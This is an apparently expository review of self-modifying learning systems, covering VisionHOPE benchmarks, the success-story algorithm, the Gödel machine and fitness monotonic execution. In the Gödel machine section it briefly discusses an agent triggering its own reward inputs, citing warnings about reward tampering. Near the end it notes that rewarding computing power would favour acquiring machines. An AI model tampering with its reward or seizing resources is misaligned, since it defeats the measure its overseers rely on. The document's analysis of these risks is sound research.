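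| Size (millions of weights) | DeiT | Mamba-Reg | ViT³ | Vision-TTT | VisionHOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (6–9) | 72.2 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| Small (22–28) | 79.8 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| Base (87–102) | 81.8 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.4 |

VisionHOPE leads the next best network in each row by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Its lead is smaller among hierarchical networks, which reduce the resolution in stages. It scored 84.1%, 85.2% and 85.6% at the three sizes, against 84.0%, 84.9% and 85.5% for the hierarchical ViT³. Both used MESA, a technique that trains a network to match the predictions of a running average of itself. MESA alone added 0.4 to 0.5 points to VisionHOPE's scores. On object detection, the hierarchical VisionHOPE led ViT³ by 0.4 to 0.6 points. On labelling every pixel of a scene, it led by 1.4 points at the smallest size and 0.1 at the other two.

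Because comparisons between different architectures cannot show where a lead comes from, Peng and colleagues also froze some of the small single-resolution network's memories so they could not change within an image. Gradient descent still trained the frozen memories, and the content memory still changed within each image.

| What stays fixed within an image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None of the five memories | 82.3 |
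| Learning-rate and retention memories | 82.0 |
| Key and value memories | 81.9 |
| All four of these | 81.7 |

Letting the learning rule change raises accuracy by 0.6 points (the gap between the top and bottom rows), or about 300 of the 50,000 photographs. This is a cleaner test than Irie and colleagues' comparison with DeltaNet, because the two versions differ in little else. The frozen version is still partly self-referential, since its content memory produces its own target. Its accuracy of 81.7% falls between ViT³ and Vision-TTT, about where one would expect a network that adapts by a fixed rule.

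The 0.6-point difference is similar in size to the effects of other changes: reading the patches in one order instead of four lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, and dropping the extra k ⊗ k correction lowers it by 0.4. The paper reports a single accuracy for each variant and no spread between training runs, so the ranking of the middle rows could easily be noise. The gap between the top and bottom rows is more believable, particularly because freezing either pair of memories also lowered accuracy, but repeated runs would be needed to confirm it.

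Another experiment varied how often the learning rule can change. The standard small network has 14 × 14 patches and refreshes the rule after each row or column of 14. Refreshing it after every patch raised accuracy only from 82.3% to 82.4%, while the standard version ran 2.86 times as fast. More frequent self-modification seems to help little, at least on this task.

One practical argument for such a layer is that it needs less computation than attention. Attention compares every patch with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of patches, whereas VisionHOPE's grows roughly in proportion to that number. By Peng and colleagues' formulas, at the width of the base model, an attention layer needs about 2.7 times as many operations as a VisionHOPE layer for 196 patches, and about 13 times as many for 6,400. Networks that adapt by a fixed rule can have the same advantage,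 so it is not specific to self-reference.

As in HOPE, most of the learning happens through gradient descent outside the layer. Over at least 300 passes through the training photographs, gradient descent sets the starting state of every memory, the query matrix and all the ordinary weights around them, backpropagating through the memories' self-modifications over the whole scan. It minimizes a classification loss computed from labels that the memories never receive. The memories return to their learned starting states for each new image, as the 2022 matrix did for each new game.

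## Keeping only the self-changes that pay: the success-story algorithm and the Gödel machine

After training, the 2022 matrix and its successors never check whether a self-change helped. Two earlier schemes from Schmidhuber's group are built around such a check. The success-story algorithm undoes a self-change unless the rate of reward has increased since, and the Gödel machine makes a self-change only after proving that it will be beneficial. Both systems change themselves as they run, without an outer optimizer. Neither needs a neural network, since the part that changes can be a table of probabilities or any other program.

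### Reward since each change

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner with a single life. Its clock never resets, even when a new task begins, and it counts time spent learning as well as acting. The environment occasionally provides reward. The learner's policy is the set of numbers that determine what it does next, and some of its actions change the policy.

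Before each change, the learner saves the old values on a stack, from which it can remove only the top item. At certain moments it runs a test, then adds a checkpoint to the stack with the current time and the total reward so far. Values saved before later changes go above that checkpoint.

The test compares the average reward per step since the newest checkpoint with the average since the checkpoint below it. (For the oldest checkpoint, the comparison is with the average over the whole life.) If the newer average is higher, the test ends. If not, the learner restores the old values it saved after the newest checkpoint, removes that checkpoint, and tests the next one down. The checkpoints that survive always satisfy

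R/t < (R − R₁)/(t − t₁) < (R − R₂)/(t − t₂) < …

where R is the total reward at the current time t, R₁ and t₁ are the reward and time at the oldest surviving checkpoint, R₂ and t₂ belong to the next one, and so on.

Suppose a learner has earned 20 points of reward by time 100, or 0.20 per step. It changed itself at time 50, when it had 5 points, and at time 80, when it had 15. Since time 80 it has earned 5 points in 20 steps, or 0.25 per step. Since time 50 it has earned 15 points in 50 steps, or 0.30 per step. The learner undoes the change at time 80 because 0.25 is less than 0.30, even though it is above the lifetime average of 0.20. It keeps the change at time 50 because 0.30 is more than 0.20.

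The 0.30 is the average reward per step over the 30 steps before the later change, which averaged 0.33, and the 20 steps after it, which averaged 0.25. Comparing 0.25 with 0.30 therefore tests whether reward came in faster after the later change than between the two checkpoints.

A change also gets credit for the reward that later changes produce. If the change at time 50 produced no reward directly but made good changes more likely afterwards, the average since time 50 would still go up. One test can therefore cover learning, meta-learning and any further level. A change that leads to long computations with no reward lowers the average.

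The learner keeps only one history of itself, which Kirsch and Schmidhuber note may slow exploration compared with selecting among many versions in parallel.

### Seven goals in a maze

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering tested the success-story algorithm on a maze of 23 × 23 squares with seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. The learner had to find programs that reached the goals, built from nine instructions such as "step forward until the way is blocked, then turn left". It used Leonid Levin's search method, which gives each candidate program running time in proportion to its probability and so tries short, likely programs early. After each success, a fixed rule raised the probabilities of the instructions in the winning program, and the success-story algorithm could undo these changes.

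Each run had 40 rounds. The first ten used goals 1 to 4, and a harder goal was added after every ten rounds. In one condition the learner's probabilities were reset to their starting values whenever a goal was added, and in the other they carried over. The table gives the total number of steps per run, in thousands.

| | Reset when a goal joins | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule alone | 1,670 | 1,820 |
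| Fixed rule with the success-story algorithm | 1,050 | 873 |

Carrying experience over made the learner faster than starting afresh when it used the success-story algorithm, but slower when it didn't. At the end of the run with carry-over, the learner had 63 changes in force with the algorithm and 996 without it.

After finding goal 5, the learner strongly favoured the shortest program that reached it, which was a poor basis for reaching goal 6. Time then passed without enough new reward, so the success-story algorithm undid some of the changes, and the jump instruction, which goal 6 required, became more likely again. The first round with goal 6 took 85,000 steps, compared with 192,000 for the plain learner.

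Schmidhuber and colleagues give a single total for each condition and no spread between runs. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each method. This probably favoured the plain learner, because with carry-over it worked only at low rates, while the filtered learner solved all the tasks at every rate they tried. The experiment is good evidence for the filter. Its larger limitation is that the rule that raised the probabilities never changed, so it does not test whether a learner can improve its own learning rule.

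### A learner that edits its own probabilities

Another experiment in the same paper put the learning rule inside the policy. The learner ran simple instructions, such as adding or multiplying two stored numbers, and a table of probabilities determined which instruction came next. One instruction raised a chosen probability in that table by 15%. The table set how often the learner used this instruction and which probabilities it raised, so the learner could alter how it would modify itself later.

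The learner had to compute x + y, then x + y − z, and then the square, the fourth power and the eighth power of x + y − z. The tasks shifted gradually from easy to hard as the learner earned reward faster. After about 100 million attempts it computed the eighth power almost perfectly, with a program that subtracts twice and squares three times. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ attempts.

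That comparison gives the self-changes too much credit. Random search would start directly on the hardest function, while the learner worked up to it through easier ones, and the paper reports no run with the self-changes or the undoing switched off. The learner made about 500,000 self-changes, and the filter had undone all but about 200 by the end. The learner modified itself much more often soon after the start, and much less often near the end, when it had little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues find this suggestive but say it is difficult to tell how far the learner used its self-changes to get better at making them.

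The learner can also influence when the test happens. An instruction that ends a sequence of self-changes can set how many rewards must arrive before the next test, although in this experiment the number was always five. A longer wait is useful when rewards come late, but it also lets the learner keep a bad change for longer. The learner cannot change the reward or the inequality that the reward has to satisfy.

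### Lucky streaks and changing tasks

The learner cannot go back and repeat a stretch of time, so each test relies on a single stretch of experience. In the earlier example, the learner at time 80 has 15 points and a rate of about 0.33 since time 50. Suppose the change it makes now has no effect, but luck brings it 8 points in the next 20 steps instead of the expected 6 or 7. The rate since time 80 is then 0.40, against 0.36 since time 50, so the useless change passes the test.

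At time 100 the learner makes a useful change that raises its real rate to 0.36, and by time 200 it has 59 points. The rate since time 100 is 0.36, but the rate since time 80 is 0.367 because it includes the lucky stretch between times 80 and 100. So the learner undoes the useful change and keeps the useless one. Waiting longer between tests reduces the effect of luck, but it also leaves bad changes in place for longer.

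A changing environment can make the test give wrong results in a similar way. If rewards become easier to get just after a useless change, the change passes. If a harder task begins, reward drops whatever the learner has done, and the drop counts against the newest changes. If reward keeps falling regardless of what the learner does, only an empty history of changes satisfies the criterion.

cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, a small unsigned re-implementation, ran into this problem on a maze of 5 × 5 squares whose goal moved to a new corner every 200 episodes. With the strict criterion, the first batch of each new task set off a cascade that emptied the stack, so the code waits at least 200 steps before it tests a change. Over ten runs, the learner reached the goal in 83% of late episodes with the algorithm and in 70% without it. A learner that started from scratch on every task managed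 100%. The maze is so easy to relearn that carried-over experience had little to offer, which makes it a weak test of transfer but a fair illustration of how a change of task upsets the criterion.

### Proof before change

The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer whose software has two parts. One part deals with the environment and can be any existing learning program. The other, a proof searcher, looks for proofs that some rewrite of the software would be useful. A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

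The proofs start from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The initial axioms, written by people, describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial software is, what resources each computation uses, and what is known about the environment. For example, one axiom states that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits both equal 1. Another defines the utility function u, the measure of success. Usually u is the expected reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

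The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, and it divides the running time between them in the same way as Levin's method in the maze. These programs can add a line to a proof only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory contains. Every finished proof is therefore as sound as the axioms. The programs also write candidate rewrites, and the machine runs a candidate only when a proof ends with this theorem:

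u(run the candidate at time t) > u(keep the present software at time t)

The right-hand side covers everything that the present software might do later, including finding a better rewrite. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets a reward each time it presses a lever, but its initial software begins with a long preparation that earns nothing. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left, the preparation takes 400, and each later step earns one point. Keeping the present software is then worth 600 points if no other rewrite turns up, while switching to a candidate that starts pressing after 10 steps is worth 990. The proof has to rule out every case in which waiting would be better. For example, if the searcher would find a rewrite three steps later that needed only 5 steps to start, waiting would be worth 992 points and the theorem would be false.

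Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for another. He also argues that all the meta-levels collapse into one, because a proof that a rewrite increases utility must account for every later rewrite it leads to. Both claims are relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher, and require the axioms to be consistent.

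The Gödel machine's optimality also concerns its use of resources, not what it could ever work out. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a system improves under a utility function from proving that it can solve problems beyond the reach of its resources. If the machine's proof search and its access to the environment are computable with given resources, rewriting its own code does not let it compute anything that was not already computable with them.

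### Rewriting the utility function

The utility function is part of the software, so a rewrite can replace it, but the theorem still uses the present function to value the rewrite. Suppose a candidate rewrite for the lever machine installs a utility function that awards a million points for every idle step. Idling for 1,000 steps would be worth a billion points under the new function, but it is worth 0 under the present one, and keeping the present software is worth at least 600. No proof from consistent axioms can therefore show that the rewrite is better under the present function.

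The machine can replace its utility function if it proves that the switch scores better under the current one. For example, the current formula may be slow to evaluate, and a quicker formula that leads to the same choices would leave more steps for pressing the lever. After the switch, the machine uses the new function to evaluate the next rewrite. The old function still has some influence on later rewrites, because the proof had to cover the later consequences of the switch, including further changes of utility function.

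This safeguard protects the formula but not the reward signal. If u adds up reward inputs and the machine finds a way to trigger those inputs itself, doing so will count as an improvement under the present function. Schmidhuber mentions an environment in which the best policy is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible, and in which the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting. According to Ren and colleagues, Orseau and Ring warned in 2011 that agents able to act irreversibly risk deceiving themselves and tampering with their own rewards.

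### How much can the machine prove?

The main objection to the Gödel machine is that useful rewrites are rarely provable. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine must ignore some good rewrites however long it searches. The practical difficulty is worse, because the proof has to show that all cumulative future rewrites remain beneficial under the initial utility function. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) points this out, calls it "extremely hard indeed", and proposes a different architecture to avoid such proofs.

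Suppose a Gödel machine is evaluating a small change to its proof searcher, and the new version would use the same axioms. The machine cannot justify the change by arguing that the new version will make a rewrite only when it has a proof, and that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, so the machine has to justify the change in some other way.

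Schmidhuber replies that the machine can still use every improvement it can prove, and that people cannot do much either when a rewrite cannot be proved useful. He adds that the machine need not calculate exact utilities, only show which option is better. For instance, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the few steps the change takes. He also argues that the most discouraging undecidability theorems concern infinite sets of cases, whereas the machine runs for a limited time.

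The points about partial comparisons and finite lives are fair, but the comparison with people is much weaker, because engineers routinely adopt improvements without a proof. They try a change, measure the result, and go back if it fails, which is roughly what the success-story algorithm does. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine theoretically much more powerful, since measured success doesn't guarantee that a change is optimal. But the success-story algorithm can measure success without axioms about the environment, and it can undo its mistakes. If the Gödel machine's axioms are wrong about the world, a valid proof can still lead to a harmful rewrite.

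The search may also take too long. In Schmidhuber's scheme, a proof-writing program of 10 instructions drawn from a set of 50 has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷, so the search can take about 10¹⁷ times as long as running that program. This factor does not grow with the difficulty of the proof. A rewrite could reduce it, but the machine must first find the proof for that rewrite with the slow searcher.

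In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Steunebrink, who had worked with Schmidhuber on an implementation, described building an actual Gödel machine as ongoing work. The later *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement impractical and relies on experimental evidence instead. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, and benchmark tests measure the results. The agents cannot rewrite the procedure that selects which of them get to modify themselves.

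## Fitness monotonic execution: running better self-modifiers more often

The success-story algorithm follows a single learner over a single lifetime, and the 2022 self-referential weight matrix needs gradient descent to set its starting weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber designed fitness monotonic execution to avoid both limitations. It keeps many versions of a self-modifying network and gives more running time to those that earn more reward. Only the network itself computes changes to its weights. Their paper first makes two observations about self-referential networks that explain the scheme's design.

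### Why some variables must do double duty

Here, a variable is any number a network holds, whether a weight, a piece of memory or an output. In one step, a self-referential network computes a new value for each variable from the old values and the input. Kirsch and Schmidhuber treat this step as a graph, with a node for each number and a line wherever one number depends on another. They assume the graph is connected, meaning that a path along the lines joins any two nodes. At least one old value must then feed into more than one new value, which they call variable sharing.

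The proof works by counting. If there are three variables, a, b and c, and the new a depends on the old a and the old b, then only the old c is left for the new b and the new c. One of them can use it, but the other has to depend on an old value that is already in use. The same holds for any number of variables, because there are as many old values as new ones. If one new value uses two old ones, too few remain for each of the others to have its own.

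If the graph didn't have to be connected, the new a could depend only on the old a, the new b only on the old b, and so on. Nothing would be shared, but the result would be separate one-variable systems that never affect each other. Requiring a connected graph also sets a minimum amount of sharing. Connecting three old values to three new ones takes at least five lines, and using each old value once supplies only three, so at least two more uses are needed.

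Kirsch's thesis adds a condition that the 2022 statement lacks. The graph must be connected through the network's own variables, and connections through the input do not count. Without this condition, the observation is false. For example, if each of the three variables depends only on its own old value and the same input x, then x connects the graph, but no variable is shared and no weight influences another.

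The observation guarantees only a little sharing, and the outer product involves far more. Other designs compute each weight's change with one small function of the weight's address, or build the network from many small recurrent networks that share weights and pass messages to each other.

### A network with memory can imitate a self-referential one

An ordinary recurrent network has fixed weights, and only its memory, a list of numbers carried from step to step, changes as it runs. A self-referential network can rewrite its own weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that for any self-referential network and any starting weights, there is a recurrent network with fixed weights that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

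The recurrent network stores all the variables of the self-referential network in its memory. At each step, its fixed weights read those variables, carry out the update equations and write the new values back, much as an interpreter runs a program held in memory. To imitate the four-weight matrix described earlier, the network would start with that matrix's weights in memory, and its fixed weights would do the arithmetic of each update. Kirsch later based this construction on an older result that recurrent networks are Turing complete, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation a computer can.

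A self-referential network can also imitate a recurrent network, and more easily than the reverse, because a recurrent network is a self-referential network that always leaves some of its variables, the weights, unchanged.

The proof shows that a suitable recurrent network exists, but not how large it must be or whether training would find it. In general, the memory must hold everything that the self-referential network can change, and the interpreter's own weights add to the network's size. Kirsch and Schmidhuber accept that one design may be easier to train than the other. But if an outer optimizer sets the starting values, self-reference gives a network no behaviour that memory could not also provide.

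Without a meta-optimizer, a recurrent network's weights stay at their random initial values. Its memory still changes, but the fixed weights that control those changes may be unable to run any useful program. A self-referential network also starts with random weights, but it can change all of them, so it has at least a chance of escaping a bad start.

In 2022 Kirsch and Schmidhuber concluded that their scheme requires a self-referential network, though they noted in a footnote that random fixed weights might be enough if they left the memory enough freedom. In his thesis, Kirsch says only that self-referential networks are "well suited". This is more accurate because, by their own second observation, a recurrent network with the right fixed weights would work just as well. A self-referential network also has a fixed part, the human-written update equations, which act as the interpreter.

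### The algorithm

Fitness monotonic execution starts with a set that contains one network with random weights, a task that gives reward, and a rule that turns fitness into a probability. It then repeats three steps for as long as it runs:

1. Pick a network from the set, with a probability that rises with its fitness.
2. Run the network on the task for 1,000 steps. Its inputs include a feedback signal, and it changes its own weights at every step.
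3. Add the network to the set as it stands after those 1,000 steps.

Fitness is the average reward per step over a network's lifetime. "Monotonic" means that a network with higher fitness gets more running time.

The third step adds a new version and keeps the one it came from. A run that ruins a network therefore wastes only 1,000 steps, because the earlier version can be run again. The success-story algorithm protects against bad changes in a similar way, by restoring saved values.

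The network has three layers with 32 hidden units, and each layer is a version of the 2022 matrix. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 3,200 weights. Apart from its size, the main difference from the earlier design is that the update now also applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, to the two values it subtracts, so no weight can change by more than 2 in one step. In the four-weight example where each change made the next one larger, this would limit how fast the weights grow, but they could still grow a great deal over 1,000 steps.

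The algorithm also needs randomness. If the network and the task were both deterministic, every run of a given network would end with the same weights, so picking it again would add nothing. The network samples its actions from a probability distribution, and the task may be random too. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also tried feeding the network noise as an extra input, but this did not help when the other sources provided enough randomness.

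In a self-modifying network, a random action leads to a different observation or reward, and the current weights determine how that affects the next weights. Hill climbing instead adds random numbers directly to the weights. A self-modifying network could in principle come to protect the weights that matter and let others vary. Any improvement it made to its own mutations would have to come through the way its weights respond to the effects of random actions.

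### How strongly the sampling favours the best

The set of networks would otherwise grow forever, so Kirsch and Schmidhuber sort them into 100 buckets that evenly cover the range from the lowest current fitness to the highest. Each bucket keeps its 100 most recent networks, for a maximum of 10,000. The algorithm samples networks from higher buckets exponentially more often, with a reported "exponential base" of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

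The paper does not specify the exponent on the base, which could be read in at least two ways. The exponent may be the bucket's position in the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The top bucket would then be 485 million times as likely as the bottom one, but only about 1.22 times as likely as the one just below it. Or the exponent may be the bucket's number, which would make each bucket 485 million times as likely as the one below.

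Suppose the set holds three networks with average rewards of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.50. The range is 0.50, and the second network is ten buckets below the first. The table gives each network's chance of running next.

| Average reward | If the exponent is the position in the range | If the exponent is the bucket number |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 12% | about 1 in 10⁸⁷ |
| 0.50 | about 1 in 550 million | effectively zero |

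On the first reading, both good networks keep developing and the poor one effectively stops. On the second, only the best network ever runs, which Kirsch and Schmidhuber mention as a special case where all the probability goes to the current best. The first reading seems more likely, because 100 buckets would be pointless if only the top one mattered.

The difference matters for the claim that selection favours networks that are good at improving themselves. Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, prove for a much simpler system that selection favours such higher-order traits if at least two versions survive each round, but not if only the best one does. A trait whose benefit comes late is lost unless its carrier survives while another version is still ahead. If the result carries over, the greedy version of fitness monotonic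 execution may not produce the intended selection for self-improvement.

On the first reading, the strength of selection also depends on the worst network in the set. If a fourth network with an average reward of 0 joins the three in the table, the range of rewards doubles, and the second network is only five buckets below the best. Its chance of running rises from 12% to 27%, although neither it nor the best network has changed.

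### Two bandits and a pole

The first task was a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, one that always paid 1 and one that always paid 0. After about 40 rounds of running and selecting, the set contained a network that always chose the paying lever. If each round was one run, that took about 40,000 pulls.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared this with hill climbing on the same network. They replaced the self-changes with random noise of a tuned, fixed size and, according to Kirsch, kept the selection scheme identical. Hill climbing found the solution just as quickly. This is unsurprising, because the solution is a lasting preference for one lever, and a random network has a fair chance of favoring that lever from the start.

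The second task was Cartpole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. It took many more rounds than the first, and here the self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing. The best policy balanced the pole for about 100 steps, well short of the 200 or 500 steps at which common versions of the task end an attempt. Both comparisons used five random seeds.

In the third task, the bandit's rewarding lever switched at random intervals, so a fixed preference for one lever no longer worked. The network had to detect when a lever stopped giving rewards and try the other. It learned to do this only when it received the reward as an input.

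The version without reward is a weak control. No network could have passed it, because nothing else in the input shows which lever gives reward. It does confirm that the successful network used the feedback. The result is still interesting because selection alone, starting from random weights and without gradient descent, produced a network that learns from reward during its lifetime. This is meta-learning in the sense used here, with selection as the outer loop.

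This result does not show any further level of learning to learn. Kirsch captions it "Learning to learn (to learn?)", and the doubt is justified because a recurrent network with ordinary memory can also learn to switch levers. The paper does not compare against such a network or report a hill-climbing run on this task.

### Does the network get better at changing itself?

The abstract of the 2022 paper states that the network "improves its self-modifications". The body makes a weaker claim, that the faster progress on Cartpole "suggests" that selection favours good strategies for self-modification as well as good policies. The argument is that both methods select in the same way, so the advantage must come from the changes. Since the network produces those changes, it must have become better at producing them.

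The last step does not follow, because the self-changes could have been better than random noise from the first round without improving afterwards. Hill climbing with fixed-size noise is a weak baseline for a network with thousands of weights. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (Yom, 2026) roughly estimates that if the loss curves upwards in every direction, nearly all of a random step's length lies in directions that only increase the loss, and the best possible gain per step shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of weights. The self-modifying network builds each change from the outer product of two short lists of activations, so its changes may fall along fewer directions, and ones related to what the network observes. That advantage would come from the outer product, which people designed, and would not require any improvement in the learning rule.

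The self-modifying network also changes within a run, at each of the 1,000 steps, so it can react to a falling pole and behave differently in the next attempt. In hill climbing, noise replaces the self-changes, so the weights apparently stay fixed until the run ends. Some of the gap on Cartpole could come from the self-modifying network's ordinary adaptation during a run.

Yom raises another problem, about when a version is kept. In a small simulation, a hidden ability drifts back towards zero, and measurable performance follows it with a delay. Of ten random trajectories from the same starting point, the best one peaked in ability at about time 0.25. The trajectories were easiest to tell apart by their performance at about time 1, but by then the winner had already lost the ability that made it win. A method that breeds from the state it has just evaluated will therefore keep the winner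 too late.

Fitness monotonic execution scores a network on its whole run but breeds from its final weights. If a network finds a good way of changing itself at step 200 and has overwritten it by step 1,000, selection still rewards the run, even though the stored weights no longer contain that method. Nobody has measured whether this happens on Cartpole. But self-modification makes it more likely than in ordinary evolution, where the weights stay fixed during evaluation.

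One fairly easy control would be to freeze the weights that produce the key, the query and the learning rates at their random starting values, while letting the output weights change as before. If the network then learned Cartpole just as quickly, the changing learning rule would have contributed nothing. Peng and colleagues ran this kind of test on VisionHOPE by freezing some of its memories.

A more direct test would take one network from early in a Cartpole run and one from late in it, reset the output weights of both to the same random values, and let both continue. If the late network recovers faster, its way of changing itself has improved. It would be best to repeat this on a task neither network has seen, because the late network might just have weights that suit Cartpole.

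Self-modification should also be compared with a stronger form of hill climbing, CMA-ES, an established method that learns the shape of its random noise as it runs. According to Yom, it shrinks the noise in directions where changes hurt performance and enlarges it in directions where they have helped. For a layer of 3,200 weights, it would have to store about ten million numbers, which current hardware can handle easily. If self-modification also beat CMA-ES, it would be harder to attribute the Cartpole result to a poor baseline.

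The Cartpole result is reasonable evidence that self-modification plus selection can beat crude random search on a small control task, but weak evidence that the modifications improve over time. Schmidhuber and colleagues had much the same doubt about their learner in 1997.

### What the outer loop still does

Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether fitness monotonic execution is itself a minimal meta-optimizer, but their hill-climbing baseline suggests that it is. Hill climbing uses the same selection, and most people would call it an optimizer. Fitness monotonic execution only replaces hill climbing's random noise with the network's own self-modifications, so the outer loop still evaluates changes but no longer generates them.

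Selection depends on several hand-chosen numbers, including the 100 buckets, the base of e²⁰ and the 1,000 steps per run. Run length affects which improvements count. If a self-change lowers reward now but raises it 5,000 steps later, the network carrying it must be picked several more times before its score reflects the benefit, and until then it looks worse than other networks.

The reward also comes from outside the system. Kirsch says the system settles on a fixed solution and stops improving, which he considers expected with such simple tasks. He thinks the system would have to generate its own reward to keep improving indefinitely. That reward could be artificial curiosity, which rewards a system for progress in learning about its environment, or the amount of computing power an agent obtains. He also suggests that extra reward could stop bringing extra running time above a certain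 level, since organisms in nature do not need to become ever fitter once they have found a niche. This would leave room for more varied solutions.

The proposals to use curiosity or computing power as the reward come without experiments. A curiosity reward would give the network some influence over what it is rewarded for, because what counts as progress depends on what it already knows. The formula for measuring progress would still be fixed unless the network could rewrite that too. Rewarding computing power looks riskier, because it would favour any way of getting more machines, useful or not.

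Selection does not need gradients, so networks could modify more than their weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber mention networks that add or remove their own units, change their operations, or determine which variables are shared. The networks would then control some of the wiring that is now designed by hand. In the existing experiments, the networks interact only by competing for execution time.

### Follow-ups to 2026

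The 2022 paper describes its experiments as minimalistic and as a starting point for larger ones. The final revision of Kirsch's thesis, from December 2025, contains the same three tasks with no new runs. No independent replication or larger test of fitness monotonic execution seems to have appeared by October 2026.

Related work uses parts of this idea. In *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods* (2024), Coward, Lu and colleagues let mutation rates mutate themselves in population-based training, which tunes the settings of many networks while they train. They report that this made the results less sensitive to the initial settings. Only the mutation rates are self-referential in that method. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) goes further by putting the mechanism that produces mutations inside the network.

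Yom's proposal resembles fitness monotonic execution. The agent's weights and activations evolve together under fixed laws that include some randomness, and the agent's current state affects how it mutates. To deal with the timing problem, the method runs each variant ahead for a while before choosing a winner, then continues from an earlier point on the winner's path. An outer loop remains, with only a few parameters to tune. Yom writes that the original vision of a network that rewrites its own learning algorithm as it learns "has not been realized in experiments". The Cartpole result is perhaps the closest to a counterexample, but it is hard to count as one without the missing controls.

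## A toy population in which selection acts on how fast lineages improve

On Cartpole, nobody can tell whether selection favoured networks that were better at changing themselves, because a network's skill at the task and its way of changing are both encoded in the same few thousand weights. A toy model can separate the two. Each genome is a list of numbers that a parent passes to its children. The first number is how well the genome performs now, and the others affect only how its descendants will perform. Selection acts on the first number alone. If the others also rise, selection is doing at least part of what a meta-optimizer would do.

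### Numeric Fitness World

Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, built a model of this kind and called it Numeric Fitness World. A genome has two numbers, X and R, and its fitness is X. A child's numbers are

new X = X + noise × 1.05^R

new R = R + noise

where each noise term is a new random number with average 0 and standard deviation 1. With R = 0, a child's X typically differs from its parent's by about 1, and with R = 14 by about 2. R does nothing for the genome that carries it. It only widens the scatter of the children, which makes it more likely that one of them lands far above its parent.

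Frans and Witkowski compared three ways of choosing parents. In the population version, each genome's share of the population shrinks every generation, faster if its fitness ranks low, so weaker lineages can last for several generations. In the greedy version, only the fittest genome survives and produces all 1,000 children. In the random drift version, fitness has no effect. R rose steadily in the population version, so X grew faster and faster. R showed no trend in the other two. The greedy version led at first, but the population version later overtook it.

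The greedy version fails because its 1,000 children all have the same parent, so the same R determined how widely their X values scattered. The child with the highest X has it by luck, since its own new R did not affect its X.

### One survivor or two

Lu and colleagues extended the model to any number of levels. Their genome is a list x⁰, x¹, x² and so on, with fitness x⁰. Every generation, each number increases by the next one in the list, plus noise:

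new x⁰ = x⁰ + x¹ + noise

new x¹ = x¹ + x² + noise

Only noise changes the last number. x¹ is how fast fitness improves, x² is how fast that speed increases, and each further number adds another order of meta-learning.

Three genomes with three numbers each show how selection acts on them. The table leaves out the noise and lets all three continue.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
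| After one update | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 1.5, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| After two | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 2.5, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| After three | (1, 0, 0) | (4.5, 3.5, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

After one update, the fitness values are 1, 0.5 and 0. If selection keeps only the best genome, A survives, and its copies stay at 1 permanently. If selection keeps two, B also survives and overtakes A by reaching 2 at the next update.

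B's third number did not affect the first selection. Even if it had been 1,000, B's fitness after one update would still have been 0.5. B's second number did matter, since B would have beaten A in that selection if the number had been 1.5 instead of 0.5.

Something similar happens in bacteria. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* describes an experiment by Woods and colleagues with two strains from a long-running culture. One strain was initially 6.3% fitter, as measured over about seven generations. After the strains had evolved separately for 883 generations, the other was 2.1% fitter, and the reversal was repeatable. Selecting only for initial fitness would have eliminated the strain that later became fitter.

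### The two theorems

Lu and colleagues prove a general result for each case. If only the single best genome survives each round, raising one meta-parameter of second or higher order in one genome does not change the expected number of that genome's descendants. A second-order parameter affects fitness only after two updates, but the first selection comes after one. After that selection, either every genome descends from the altered one or none does, and the raised parameter has no effect on which of these happens.

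The theorem allows selection on x¹, but only if members of the starting population differ in x¹. B, for example, would have won with a higher second number. Once a single-survivor run has started, all the genomes in a generation are siblings, and their parent's x¹ shifted them all by the same amount, so selection doesn't act on x¹ either. This matches the simulations, in which fitness under single-survivor selection hardly depended on the number of meta-parameters.

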